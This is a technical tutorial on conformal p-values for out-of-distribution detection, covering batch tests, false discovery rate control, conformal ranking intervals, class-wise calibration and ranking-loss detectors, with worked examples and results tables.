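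$$P\Big(p_1 = \tfrac{j}{n+1},\; p_2 = \tfrac{k}{n+1}\Big) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{(n+1)(n+2)} & \text{if } j = k,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)} & \text{if } j \ne k. \end{cases}$$

The same probabilities arise if the second p-value is a copy of the first with probability 1/(n + 2) and an independent draw otherwise. The correlation between the two is therefore exactly 1/(n + 2). Applying any function G, such as the logarithm, to both p-values does not change this correlation.

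With 1,000 calibration examples the correlation is about 0.001, which looks harmless. But a batch of m inputs contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair contributes to the variance of a sum:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m G(p_i)\Big) = m\Big(1 + \frac{m-1}{n+2}\Big)\operatorname{Var}\big(G(p_1)\big).$$

For a batch of 3,000 inputs, the variance is almost four times what it would be for independent p-values, so the standard deviation is almost twice as large.

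### How Fisher's test fails

The statistician R. A. Fisher devised a test of the hypothesis that every p-value in a collection comes from an ordinary case, which here means that the whole batch is ID. It adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

$$S = -2\sum_{i=1}^m \log p_i.$$

Small p-values make S large. If the p-values are independent and uniform, S follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom and a mean of 2m. The test rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level when S exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution. Fisher's test is useful for OOD detection because it can detect a batch of mildly unusual inputs, none of which would stand out alone.

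Conformal p-values leave the mean of S almost unchanged but widen its distribution. Bates and colleagues work out the consequence for large n, with the batch size a fixed multiple of the calibration size, m = γn. The probability of rejecting a batch that is entirely ID tends to the upper tail of the standard normal distribution beyond $1.645/\sqrt{1+\gamma}$, when it should be the tail beyond 1.645. For a particular calibration set the error is the tail beyond $1.645 + \sqrt{\gamma}\,W$, where W is a standard normal number that represents the luck of the calibration draw. These formulas give the following errors for a nominal 5% test:

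| Batch size relative to calibration set (γ) | Average error | Error that one calibration set in ten reaches or exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 12% | 36% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 72% |
| 10 | 31% | 99% |

The median calibration set gives an error of 5% whatever the batch size, so a team that tries the test once and sees nothing wrong has learned little. At γ = 3, the test rejects at least 72% of ID batches with one calibration set in ten, and fewer than 0.01% with another one in ten. In the second case, it probably misses many OOD batches. Small batches cause little trouble. For ten inputs and 1,000 calibration examples, the formula gives an average error of 5.1%.

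An obvious repair is to divide S by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$, the factor by which its standard deviation has grown. This makes the test much too conservative, because it shrinks the mean as well. The correct version shrinks only the deviation from the mean,

$$S' = 2m + \frac{S - 2m}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}},$$

and compares S′ with the usual chi-squared threshold. Its error is 5% on average over calibration sets when n is large. A user who wants an error of at most 5% for 90% of calibration sets has to divide the deviation by $1 + 0.78\sqrt{\gamma}$ instead, which for γ = 3 means dividing by 2.35 rather than 2. Calibration-conditional p-values also keep Fisher's test valid for most calibration sets, but they lose more power than this correction when the batch is comparable in size to the calibration set.

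Some other ways of combining p-values, including the harmonic mean and a method by Simes, remain valid on average despite this kind of dependence. They work best when a batch contains one or two extremely small p-values, but conformal p-values can't be that small unless the calibration set is large. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, half of the ten inputs in each bad batch were OOD but only moderately unusual, and these two methods detected none of the bad batches.

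### Positive regression dependence

Identifying individual OOD inputs is easier to justify than testing the batch as a whole, because the p-values depend on each other in a benign way called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the ID inputs. Under PRDS, as the p-value of any one ID input rises, the probability that the batch's p-values are large never falls. "Large" can mean any condition that stays true when p-values increase, such as at least five of them exceeding 0.1.

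An example shows why this holds. Suppose four calibration examples and one ID input have the scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 between them, and the input is equally likely to have any of the five. If it has 50, its p-value is 1/5 and the calibration scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40. If it has 10, its p-value is 1 and the calibration scores are 20, 30, 40 and 50. In general, when this input has a larger p-value, the calibration set is missing a lower score, so each of its scores, in sorted order, is at least as high. Higher calibration scores can raise the p-values of the other inputs but never lower them.

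Bates and colleagues prove this for ID inputs that are independent of one another and of the calibration data. The OOD inputs can have any distribution and may depend on each other. If scores can tie, the proof requires breaking ties at random.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The false discovery proportion is the share of ID inputs among those flagged in a batch, or zero if the detector flags nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this proportion, and is often closer to what a user cares about than the false alarm rate. For example, a bank that investigates flagged payments wants most of its investigations to concern real fraud. A false alarm rate of 1% doesn't ensure this if fraud is much rarer than 1%.

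Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure for limiting the FDR in 1995. The user chooses a limit α, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. The procedure flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose a batch has ten inputs, the calibration set has 99 examples and α is 10%. The sorted p-values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.06, 0.25, 0.38, 0.56, 0.71 and 0.93. The relevant comparisons are:

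| Rank k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Limit αk/m | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The fourth-smallest p-value is the largest that meets its limit, so the procedure flags the four inputs with the smallest p-values. This includes the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit. The limits are based on an estimate of the share of flags that are false. If all ten inputs were ID, on average 0.4 of them would have a p-value of 0.04 or less. The batch has four such p-values, so the estimated share of false flags is 0.4/4, or 10%.

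A theorem by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli says that the procedure controls the FDR for PRDS p-values. Bates and colleagues can therefore conclude that

$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha\,\frac{m_0}{m},$$

where $m_0$ is the number of ID inputs in the batch. If the whole batch is ID, every flag is false and the FDR equals the probability of flagging anything at all, so that probability is at most α.

Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) prove in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* that the FDR bound becomes an equality when α(n + 1)/m is a whole number and no scores tie. In the example, α(n + 1)/m = 0.1 × 100/10 = 1, so with six ID inputs in the batch the FDR would be exactly 6%.

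Flagging a lone OOD input in a large batch takes a large calibration set. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the procedure can flag that input only if n + 1 is at least m/α. For a batch of 1,000 and a limit of 10%, it needs at least 9,999 calibration examples. If 100 inputs in that batch all score higher than every calibration example, 99 calibration examples are enough. Marandon and colleagues suggest using about as many calibration examples as test inputs when the data allow it, and say that this worked reasonably well in their experiments.

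The factor $m_0/m$ means that the procedure is stricter than necessary when many inputs are OOD. If 40% of the batch is OOD, a limit of 10% produces an FDR of only 6%. A correction by the statistician John Storey estimates the share of ID inputs from the large p-values, since OOD inputs rarely have them:

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{i : p_i > \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}.$$

The user then runs the procedure with α divided by this estimate. In the example, λ is 0.5 and three p-values exceed it, so the estimate is 4/5. The limits rise from 0.01k to 0.0125k, so the fifth p-value, 0.06, falls under its limit of 0.0625 and the procedure flags five inputs.

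Storey's correction can break FDR control for PRDS p-values in general, but Bates and colleagues prove that it preserves FDR control for conformal p-values, provided λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1).

### Results on seven datasets

Like the marginal guarantee for false alarms, the FDR bound holds on average over calibration sets, so the FDR for a particular set may exceed it. Bates and colleagues measured the FDR for individual sets in the experiments with a 20% FDR limit mentioned earlier. They repeatedly split seven benchmark datasets into training, calibration and test data. Half of the ID examples were shared between training an isolation forest and calibration, with at most 2,000 used for calibration. For each split, they drew 100 test sets, each 90% ID and 10% OOD, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with Storey's correction. They then averaged the false discovery proportion over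 the 100 test sets to get one FDR per calibration set.

In a second experiment, they divided test sets of 1,000 inputs into batches of ten, combined the p-values in each batch by Fisher's method, and applied the same procedure to the batches, with a limit of 10%. The design followed their simulations, in which one batch in ten contained OOD inputs. The results below are for ordinary conformal p-values, in percent. "Worst tenth" is the FDR that one calibration set in ten reached or exceeded.

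| Dataset | Single inputs: mean FDR | Worst tenth | OOD inputs detected | Batches: mean FDR | Worst tenth | OOD batches detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object images (ALOI) | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 0.1 |
| Forest cover | 9.9 | 29.7 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 18.4 |
| Credit card fraud | 19.1 | 22.8 | 67.9 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 98.1 |
| Network intrusions (KDD Cup 99) | 19.4 | 23.0 | 75.4 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 100 |
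| Mammography | 18.7 | 28.6 | 17.6 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 59.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 20.2 | 26.6 | 41.7 | 8.4 | 14.1 | 96.8 |
| Space shuttle | 19.6 | 22.8 | 98.1 | 9.4 | 14.2 | 100 |

The mean FDR stayed within the 20% limit everywhere except on the digits, where it was 20.2%, close enough to the limit to be sampling noise. But in 13 of the 14 cases, at least a tenth of the calibration sets gave an FDR above the limit. The excess was moderate where the detector worked well, as on the shuttle and credit card data, and larger where it flagged few inputs.

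Testing batches of ten detected far more than testing single inputs, even with the stricter limit. On the mammography data, the detection rate rose from 18% to 60%. However, someone still has to find out which of the ten inputs in a flagged batch are unusual. Fisher's test did little harm here because each batch was tiny compared with the calibration set of more than 1,000 examples.

### Learning the score from the batch

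The isolation forest in these experiments was trained only on ID data, without information about the directions in which OOD inputs would differ. The test batch contains unlabelled OOD inputs, which Marandon and colleagues use in a method called AdaDetect.

AdaDetect divides the ID data into a training part and a calibration part. It then mixes the calibration examples with the test batch and trains an ordinary two-class classifier to distinguish the training part from this mixture. The classifier can learn to recognise OOD inputs because they occur only in the mixture, but it can't reliably separate ID inputs, which occur on both sides. The detection score is the predicted probability that an input belongs to the mixture. AdaDetect then computes conformal p-values from the calibration scores and applies Benjamini-Hochberg, as usual.

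The guarantee still holds even though the classifier is trained on the calibration and test data, because the training doesn't use information about which members of the mixture are calibration examples and which are test inputs. Shuffling the mixture leaves the score function unchanged, so the scores of the calibration examples and the ID test inputs remain exchangeable, although they are no longer independent. Marandon and colleagues prove that this is enough for PRDS, the FDR bound and Storey's correction. A bad classifier detects fewer OOD inputs but doesn't raise the FDR above the limit.

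They compared AdaDetect with the approach of Bates and colleagues on batches of 1,000 inputs, of which 100 were OOD, using 5,000 ID examples and an FDR limit of 10%. With a random forest as the classifier, AdaDetect detected 99% of OOD inputs on the shuttle data, while an isolation forest trained on ID data detected 45%. (The 98% in the table above came from a looser limit, Storey's correction and more training data.) On credit card fraud, AdaDetect detected 85% and the isolation forest 39%. On mammography, they detected 48% and 5%. The average false discovery proportion was at most 10% for every method on every dataset.

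The choice of classifier mattered greatly. When the task was to find handwritten nines among fours, the random forest detected 3% of the nines, while a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, detected 93%. A convolutional network trained only on fours also detected 3%, so the gain required training on the unlabelled nines, not just a better image model.

AdaDetect has to train a new classifier for every batch, and the batch must contain enough OOD inputs for the classifier to learn from. In the theoretical analysis by Marandon and colleagues, the share of OOD inputs must be well above $\sqrt{V/m}$, where V measures the complexity of the family of classifiers. If a large batch contains only one OOD input, the classifier can learn almost nothing from it, and a score trained on ID data may do better.

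The proofs require only exchangeability, so they also cover inputs that share a disturbance. In one simulation, Marandon and colleagues added the same random offset to all measurements, including the calibration examples. When the offset was large, applying Storey's correction to p-values computed from the known ID distribution gave an FDR well above the limit. Conformal p-values kept the FDR within the limit because the offset moved the calibration and test scores together and did not change their ranks. An offset that affected only the test batch would not cancel.

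### The joint distribution of the p-values

The copying rule for two p-values extends to the whole batch. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) shows that the p-values of m ID inputs behave like draws from a Pólya urn. The urn starts with n + 1 balls, one for each possible p-value. After each draw, the ball goes back with another ball of the same value. After i draws, the next p-value therefore copies an earlier one with probability i/(n + 1 + i) and is otherwise a fresh uniform draw.

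This distribution depends only on n and m, whatever the model, score or data, as long as the scores are exchangeable and have no ties. We can therefore use it to answer questions about a whole batch that the FDR does not answer. For example, with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 ID inputs, the number of p-values of at most 0.01 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 4.4, compared with about 3.1 if the p-values were independent.

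Gazin and colleagues use the distribution to bound the share of small p-values at all thresholds simultaneously. Let $\hat F_m(t)$ be the share of the m ID inputs with a p-value of at most t. Then, for any margin λ between 0 and 1,

$$P\Big(\hat F_m(t) > t + \lambda \text{ for some } t\Big) \le \left[1 + \frac{2\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda\tau}{\sqrt{n+m}}\right] e^{-2\tau\lambda^2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{nm}{n+m}.$$

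The quantity τ acts as an effective sample size and is always smaller than both n and m. With 1,000 calibration examples, a batch of a million inputs has an effective sample size of only 999, because the extra inputs don't reduce the error in the calibration set.

The result also implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false discovery proportion is at most m(t + λ) divided by the number of flagged inputs, whatever threshold t the user picks. For n = m = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the margin λ is about 0.062. If 120 inputs have a p-value of at most 0.01, the bound is (10 + 62)/120, or 60%, while the Benjamini-Hochberg estimate is 10/120, about 8%. The bound is much larger because the margin allows for 62 extra false flags at every threshold, although the number of false flags at a threshold of 0.01 has a standard deviation of only 4.4. The DKW envelope for a single calibration set has the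 same weakness.

### Bounds for the batch at hand

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, replace the constant margin with one that narrows near zero. They give two reasons why users need more than a limit on the FDR. An FDR of 10% is an average, so the proportion of false flags in the current batch may be much higher. Users must also fix the limit beforehand, so an analyst who tries 5%, finds too few inputs and moves to 10% no longer has the guarantee.

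Their method simulates the joint distribution directly. Each simulation draws n + m uniform random numbers, treats the first n as calibration scores and the rest as test scores, and computes the p-values. It records the largest excess of the share of p-values below t over t itself, divided by $\sqrt{t(1-t)}$, for thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. If $\hat T$ is a suitably high quantile of these records, the bound on the share of small p-values is

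$$t + \hat T\sqrt{t(1-t)}.$$

The bound is the same below 0.01 as it is at 0.01. The simulation uses only the two sample sizes from the user's data, and the guarantee holds for any number of simulations.

Two refinements tighten the resulting bound on false discoveries. The first uses the bound for a smaller set of flagged inputs to tighten the bound for a larger one. If the 50 inputs with the smallest p-values include at most three false flags, extending the set to the 60 smallest can add at most ten more. The larger set therefore has at most 13 false flags, even if its original bound was 20. The second refinement estimates an upper limit on the number of ID inputs in the batch and uses it in place of m.

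In simulations with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, 10% of them OOD, the bound was above the true proportion at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, compared with a target of 90. Song and colleagues also applied a variant to a drug discovery dataset, where a false discovery is a selected drug and target protein that bind too weakly. There the bound held at every threshold in 92 of 100 runs.

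Using the same data, Song and colleagues imitated an analyst who starts at an FDR limit of 5% and raises it 5 points at a time until the procedure selects at least 5% of the candidates. The final limit often understated the true proportion of false discoveries, while the simultaneous bound remained above it. They acknowledge that a bound covering every threshold is looser than necessary at any single one. The bound is therefore more useful to someone who expects to explore several thresholds than to someone who can commit to one FDR limit in advance.

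### Using the time, place or group of each input

All of these methods treat the inputs in a batch as interchangeable until their scores are known, but users sometimes have other information about which inputs are likely to be out-of-distribution. For example, attacks on a computer network may cluster in certain hours, so a moderately unusual connection is more suspicious at those times. Giving such inputs extra weight means treating test inputs differently from one another, which breaks the exchangeability that the FDR proofs rely on.

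Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) get around this in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* by pairing each test input with an additional ID example, called its mirror. They compute conformal p-values for both members of the pair and divide both p-values by the same weight, which is larger where OOD inputs seem more common. The weights may depend on the test data, but the calculation must give the same weights if any test input swaps places with its mirror. An ID input is then equally likely to have the smaller or the larger weighted p-value of its pair.

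This symmetry provides an estimate of the false flags. Write $V_j$ for the weighted p-value of test input j and $\tilde V_j$ for that of its mirror. At a threshold t, the estimated false discovery proportion is

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : \tilde V_j \le t,\ \tilde V_j < V_j\}}{\#\{j : V_j \le t,\ V_j < \tilde V_j\}}.$$

The numerator counts the mirrors that look more suspicious than their test inputs, and the denominator counts the test inputs that look more suspicious than their mirrors. The procedure takes the largest threshold at which the ratio is at most α and flags the inputs counted in the denominator. Sun and colleagues prove that this controls the FDR in finite samples, assuming only exchangeability within each pair.

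The method uses up one ID example per test input in addition to the calibration set. It also can't flag just a few inputs. The numerator is at least 1, so with a limit of 10% it flags either no inputs or at least ten. The method suits large batches in which OOD inputs arrive in clusters, but the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a large calibration set is better for isolated ones.

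## Ranking items with conformal guarantees

A conformal p-value gives the rank of one new score among the calibration scores. In this literature, "ranking" also describes two other tasks. In conformal full ranking, an algorithm sorts a list of items, and the method gives each item a range that contains its true rank with a chosen probability. With a ranking loss, developers train a network to rank some of its outputs above others, which changes the scores but provides no guarantee about them.

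### Why the known items' ranks are uncertain

*Transductive Conformal Inference for Full Ranking* (Fermanian, Humbert and Blanchard, 2025) describes two uses of its method. In one, a game company has ranked n players by skill, and m new players join. An algorithm predicts each player's place in the combined list, and the company wants to know how far to trust it. In the other, a user checks a lightweight ranking algorithm against a more resource-intensive one, which the user runs on only n items and treats as the truth.

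Ordinary conformal prediction can't be applied directly here, because it requires measuring the algorithm's errors on the known players. It would find a margin that covers about 90% of those errors and put that margin around each new player's predicted place. Each error is the distance between a player's predicted and true place in the combined list, and the true place is unknown even for the known players. A known player's true place, or full rank, is its rank among the known players plus the number of new players below it. With rank 1 as the weakest, the fifth of nine known players moves to eleventh place if six of the new players are weaker.

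That number follows from conformal p-values. A new item lies below the r-th lowest known item exactly when its p-value is at least (n − r + 2)/(n + 1). These p-values depend on the items' true values, which nobody observes for the new items, but if the items are exchangeable, the joint distribution of the p-values depends only on n and m. A bound on the share of p-values beyond a threshold that holds for all thresholds at once therefore bounds the full ranks of all known items at once.

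Fermanian and colleagues use such bounds to give every known item an interval, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain their items' true ranks. For each known item, they compute the largest error the algorithm could have made if the true rank is in the interval. They then take the ⌈(1 − α + δ)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these worst-case errors as the margin for new items. With 100 known items, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, this is the 93rd smallest, while a user who knew the true errors could take the 91st smallest of those. The resulting range contains a new item's true rank with probability at least 1 − α, because the extra δ in the level offsets the chance that an interval is wrong.

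The explicit formula gives very loose intervals. With 50 known items, 500 new ones and δ = 0.1, they extend about 190 places in either direction. Fermanian and colleagues therefore prefer simulation. They draw n + m random numbers, record the full ranks of the first n in order, and repeat this many times. They then look for a narrow band that contains a share 1 − δ of the simulated lists.

One test used 2,000 known and 8,000 new dishes, ranked by an imaginary diner's taste. The ranges for RankNet, a neural ranking algorithm, covered 31% of the list on average, and were about 10% longer than those of an "oracle" method that is given the true ranks. The excess length is larger when there are few known items. In simulated data with 100 known and 500 new items, almost no true rank fell outside its range, although the method was allowed to miss up to 10%.

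### The exact distribution of a known item's rank

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking*, replace the intervals with the exact probabilities of a known item's full rank. Sort all n + m items. By exchangeability, every choice of the n positions for the known items is equally likely. If k new items lie below the r-th known item, that item stands at position r + k, with r − 1 known and k new items before it. Counting the arrangements before and after it gives the negative hypergeometric distribution:

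$$P(K = k \mid r) = \binom{k+r-1}{r-1}\,\binom{n-r+m-k}{n-r} \Big/ \binom{n+m}{n}.$$

Nine known items leave ten gaps, counting the two ends, and each of ten new items is equally likely to fall into any of them. Five of the gaps lie below the fifth known item, so that item's expected full rank is 5 + 10 × 5/10 = 10. The formula gives a probability of 17% that the rank is exactly 10, and 90% that it lies between 7 and 13. The explicit bound of Fermanian and colleagues is useless here because its margin with δ = 0.1 is almost 12 places, and the rank must lie between 5 and 15 anyway.

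Distribution-informed Conformal Ranking (DCR) uses these probabilities to compute a distribution of possible errors for each known item. It averages the n distributions and takes the smallest margin at which the average reaches the target level. The table shows the average length of the ranges as a percentage of the whole list, for RankNet with a 90% target:

| Data | Oracle | Interval method | DCR |
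|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 22.1 | 41.4 | 26.7 |
| Recipes | 53.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Solubility of molecules | 62.6 | 69.8 | 62.4 |
| Anime recommendations | 80.9 | 84.2 | 80.9 |

Across three ranking algorithms and two error measures, DCR shortened the ranges by 28–37% on the simulated data and by 4–13% on the real data. Even the oracle's ranges are wide, and a range that covers 81% of a list of anime titles barely narrows down where a title belongs.

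The rank distribution is exact, but DCR applies it as if the algorithm's prediction contained no further information about the rank. If a perfect algorithm correctly put the fifth item of the example in tenth place, DCR would still assign an 83% probability to that placement being wrong. This is why DCR's ranges are too long for accurate algorithms when there are few known items. On the simulated data, the ranges contained the true rank 92–96% of the time.

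For a bad algorithm, the same shortcut can make the ranges too short. Suppose there is one known item and a very large number of new ones, and the algorithm sorts the list exactly backwards. With a 50% target, DCR's ranges would contain the true rank only about 31% of the time. The coverage theorem of Liao and colleagues therefore can't hold for every algorithm. Their proof treats a margin computed from the data as a fixed number. DCR worked well in their experiments, with coverage between 89.96% and 96.01% in all 24 settings. The interval method is safer for someone who needs a proven guarantee.

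Neither method applies directly to OOD detection, because both need a true ordering of the calibration items, which an OOD calibration set lacks. Its images are all taken to be ID, but nobody knows which of two ordinary images is truly more anomalous. The detector's scores order the images, but they can't be used as the truth when measuring the detector's own errors. A user could treat a compute-heavy detector's ordering as the truth and calibrate a lighter detector against it. The ranges would then show where the compute-heavy detector would probably rank an input, which is still no evidence that the input is OOD.

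### Comparisons instead of scores

Percentile scoring needs much less than a true ordering. It needs a fixed rule that orders inputs, good or bad, and the rule doesn't have to produce numbers. Hanselle, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction without Nonconformity Scores*, start from the known fact that any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves conformal predictions unchanged. They replace the score with a rule that compares two examples and decides which looks more ordinary. For an OOD detector, the p-value becomes

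$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{the new input looks at least as ordinary as calibration input } i\}}{n+1}.$$

Hanselle and colleagues prove that the usual guarantee holds if the comparison rule is complete (it can compare any two examples), transitive (if A looks at least as ordinary as B, and B as C, then A looks at least as ordinary as C) and continuous. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that such a rule always corresponds to some numerical score, so the method is ordinary conformal prediction in which nobody has to specify the score.

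The scale of a score therefore doesn't affect its percentile. Taking the logarithm of every distance, for example, changes no p-value. A radiologist could also supply the ordering by judging which of two scans looks stranger. If the judgements are transitive and the 999 calibration scans are already in order, ten comparisons are enough to place a new scan. The radiologist must not know which scan is new, since knowing could bias the comparison and break exchangeability.

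*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) notes that conformal prediction works with any total order, so the order can combine several criteria, for example by sorting on one quantity and breaking ties with a second.

Hanselle and colleagues leave open what happens when comparisons form cycles. If A looks more ordinary than B, B than C, and C than A, then each looks more ordinary than one of the other two. The new input's p-value is therefore 2/3 whichever item it is, but a valid p-value would be 2/3 or less at most two thirds of the time.

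However, the false alarm rate at threshold t stays below 2t for a complete rule fixed in advance. This is because only a limited number of inputs can have few wins, where an input wins a comparison if it looks at least as ordinary as the other input. Comparisons within any group of s inputs produce at least s(s − 1)/2 wins, so if no member has more than k wins, s is at most 2k + 1.

In their experiments, Hanselle and colleagues learn a numerical score from comparisons, so the learned preferences cannot form cycles. The probability that one example wins rises with the difference between the two scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons. On seven standard classification datasets, the resulting sets of labels were about as small as those from an ordinary classifier. In a simulation with 100 comparisons, the method gave smaller sets when labelled examples were scarce, but the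 advantage faded as labels were added.

### Percentiles within a class or group

Converting one detector's scores to percentiles preserves their order only if every input is compared with the same calibration set. Computing percentiles separately for each predicted class can reverse the order of two inputs.

Suppose the score is the distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class. Cats vary more than trucks, so ordinary cats have distances of up to 40, while ordinary trucks stay below 6. The calibration set contains 99 images that the classifier calls cats and 99 that it calls trucks. Forty of the cats score 20 or more, and 90 score 8 or more. Two new images then get these p-values:

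| New image | Score | p-value, all calibration images | p-value, same predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cat | 20 | 41/199 = 0.21 | 41/100 = 0.41 |
| Predicted truck | 8 | 91/199 = 0.46 | 1/100 = 0.01 |

With one calibration set for all classes, the cat looks more suspicious than the truck, even though its score is typical of cats. The truck stands out when each input is compared only with its own class, because no ordinary truck scores that high.

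Grouping also spreads false alarms more evenly. With the common calibration set and a threshold of 0.05, the detector flags every image that scores above the ninth-highest calibration score. The nine highest scores all belong to cats, so the detector flags 9% of ordinary cats and no ordinary trucks. With separate calibration sets, it flags 5% of each.

The grouped version is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Its guarantee is

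$$P(p \le t \mid \text{the ID input belongs to group } g) \le t \quad \text{for every group } g,$$

averaged over calibration sets as usual. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) states the condition that the rule for assigning groups must not depend on the calibration data. A classifier trained on other data satisfies it. The user must group the calibration images by predicted class too, even when their true labels are available. Otherwise a truck that the classifier mistakes for a cat would count as a truck during calibration and as a cat in use.

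Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, show that calibration can fail badly when the reference examples come from a different group. To look for a new particle, physicists test events in one mass range and calibrate on events from neighbouring ranges. On a public benchmark dataset, the scores of ordinary events depended on their mass, so the p-values in the tested range were too small. As a result, ordinary events alone produced an apparent excess of about 46 standard deviations. A weighted version of the p-value removed this false excess.

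Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer calibration examples per group. If 1,000 calibration images divide evenly among ten classes, each class has 100, and its smallest possible p-value is 1/101. At a threshold of 0.05, the standard deviation of the false alarm rate between calibration sets rises from 0.7 percentage points with all 1,000 images to 2.1 with 100. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, flagging inputs in every class at that threshold requires at least 19 calibration images per class, or 19,000 in total. Users with less data can merge similar classes, provided they choose the groups before they look at the calibration scores.

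A guarantee for each class doesn't cover smaller groups within the class. Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, computed class-wise p-values for a network that classifies the spectra of short-lived astronomical events. Among spectra with high anomaly scores, the resulting label sets contained the true class less often than intended. They therefore grouped the spectra by anomaly score as well as by predicted class. They also interpret one minus the p-value as the probability that the classification is wrong, which the guarantee doesn't support.

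Class-wise percentiles also compare an OOD input with whatever class the network assigns to it. The network's training classes did not include blazars, a type of active galaxy, and it labelled 10 of 11 as cataclysmic variables, a type of binary star, with a mean confidence of 0.79. Their features lay close to the centre of that class, so comparing them with its members revealed little.

### Detectors trained with a ranking loss

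SELFOOD, a method for text, changes how the classifier learns. Mekala, Samavedhi and colleagues (2023), in *SELFOOD*, rank documents within each label. A document about sport should get a higher probability for the label "sport" than a document about art does. For documents $x_1$ and $x_2$ with different labels $y_1$ and $y_2$, the training loss is

$$L = g\big(p(y_1 \mid x_2) - p(y_1 \mid x_1)\big), \qquad g(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

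An OOD document belongs to none of the labels, so ideally all its probabilities will be low. Because g is negative for negative z, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even after the order is right. This contradicts Mekala and colleagues' statement that the loss reaches zero at that point, which should prevent overconfidence.

Mekala and colleagues tested SELFOOD on every pairing of four text collections, one as in-distribution (ID) and another as out-of-distribution (OOD), with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. SELFOOD had a higher AUROC than ordinary training in 19 of 24 cases and a lower one in the other five. With BERT, restaurant reviews as ID and insurance questions about climate as OOD, the share of OOD texts missed at a 5% false alarm rate fell from 83% to 18%. With news as ID and restaurant reviews as OOD, it rose from 3% to 23%. SELFOOD needs labelled ID documents for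 training, and they warn that the resulting model may be a worse classifier.

*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks the classes within each image. The paper, accepted for the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, builds on two earlier class-ranking detectors, ExCeL and CRAFT. The method is based on the idea that a classifier's lower-ranked classes also follow a pattern. When the classifier labels an image "cat", "dog" may usually come second and "truck" near the end. The classifier may also label an OOD image "cat", but the remaining classes are less likely to follow the usual order.

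The method first finds a typical order of classes for each predicted class, then trains a new network to reproduce these orders as well as the correct label. If $l_c$ is the network's raw output for class c, the Plackett-Luce model gives the order $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_{K-1}$ the probability

$$P(\pi) = \prod_{i=0}^{K-1} \frac{e^{l_{\pi_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K-1} e^{l_{\pi_j}}}.$$

Each factor is the probability of choosing the next class from those that remain. Training raises this probability for the typical order. The detection score penalises departures from that order and from the usual sizes of the raw outputs.

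On OOD images that resemble ImageNet-200, RankOOD missed 50.05% at a 5% false alarm rate, while the best competitor, Outlier Exposure, missed 52.30%. The paper's headline reduction of 4.3% is relative and amounts to 2.25 percentage points. On OOD images that resemble CIFAR-100, RankOOD missed 53% and Outlier Exposure 31%, but Outlier Exposure trains on auxiliary outliers. RankOOD also uses some OOD examples, because Denipitiyage and colleagues fit the weights in its score on validation data that contain both ID and OOD images.

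Neither SELFOOD nor RankOOD guarantees a limit on false alarms for new inputs, because their ranking losses only encourage a useful order on the training data. A user can add a guarantee by computing conformal p-values for the finished score from separate ID inputs. The OOD examples used to set RankOOD's weights would not invalidate these p-values, but the user could not reuse the ID images from the same validation data for calibration.

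## Combining the percentiles of fourteen detectors on ImageNet

No detector is best on every dataset, and a developer without examples of the shift can't find out which one will work. Combining the scores of several detectors reduces the risk of choosing badly. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) combines fourteen detectors on ImageNet, using percentiles to put their scores on one scale. All fourteen scores for an image come from the same classifier, so the percentiles are dependent, which affects the combination's false alarm rate.

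### Why raw scores cannot simply be added

One minus the maximum softmax probability lies between 0 and 1, while a squared Mahalanobis distance can reach the thousands. If the two were added, the softmax score would hardly affect the sum. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, warn that larger scores can overwhelm smaller ones regardless of which are more informative.

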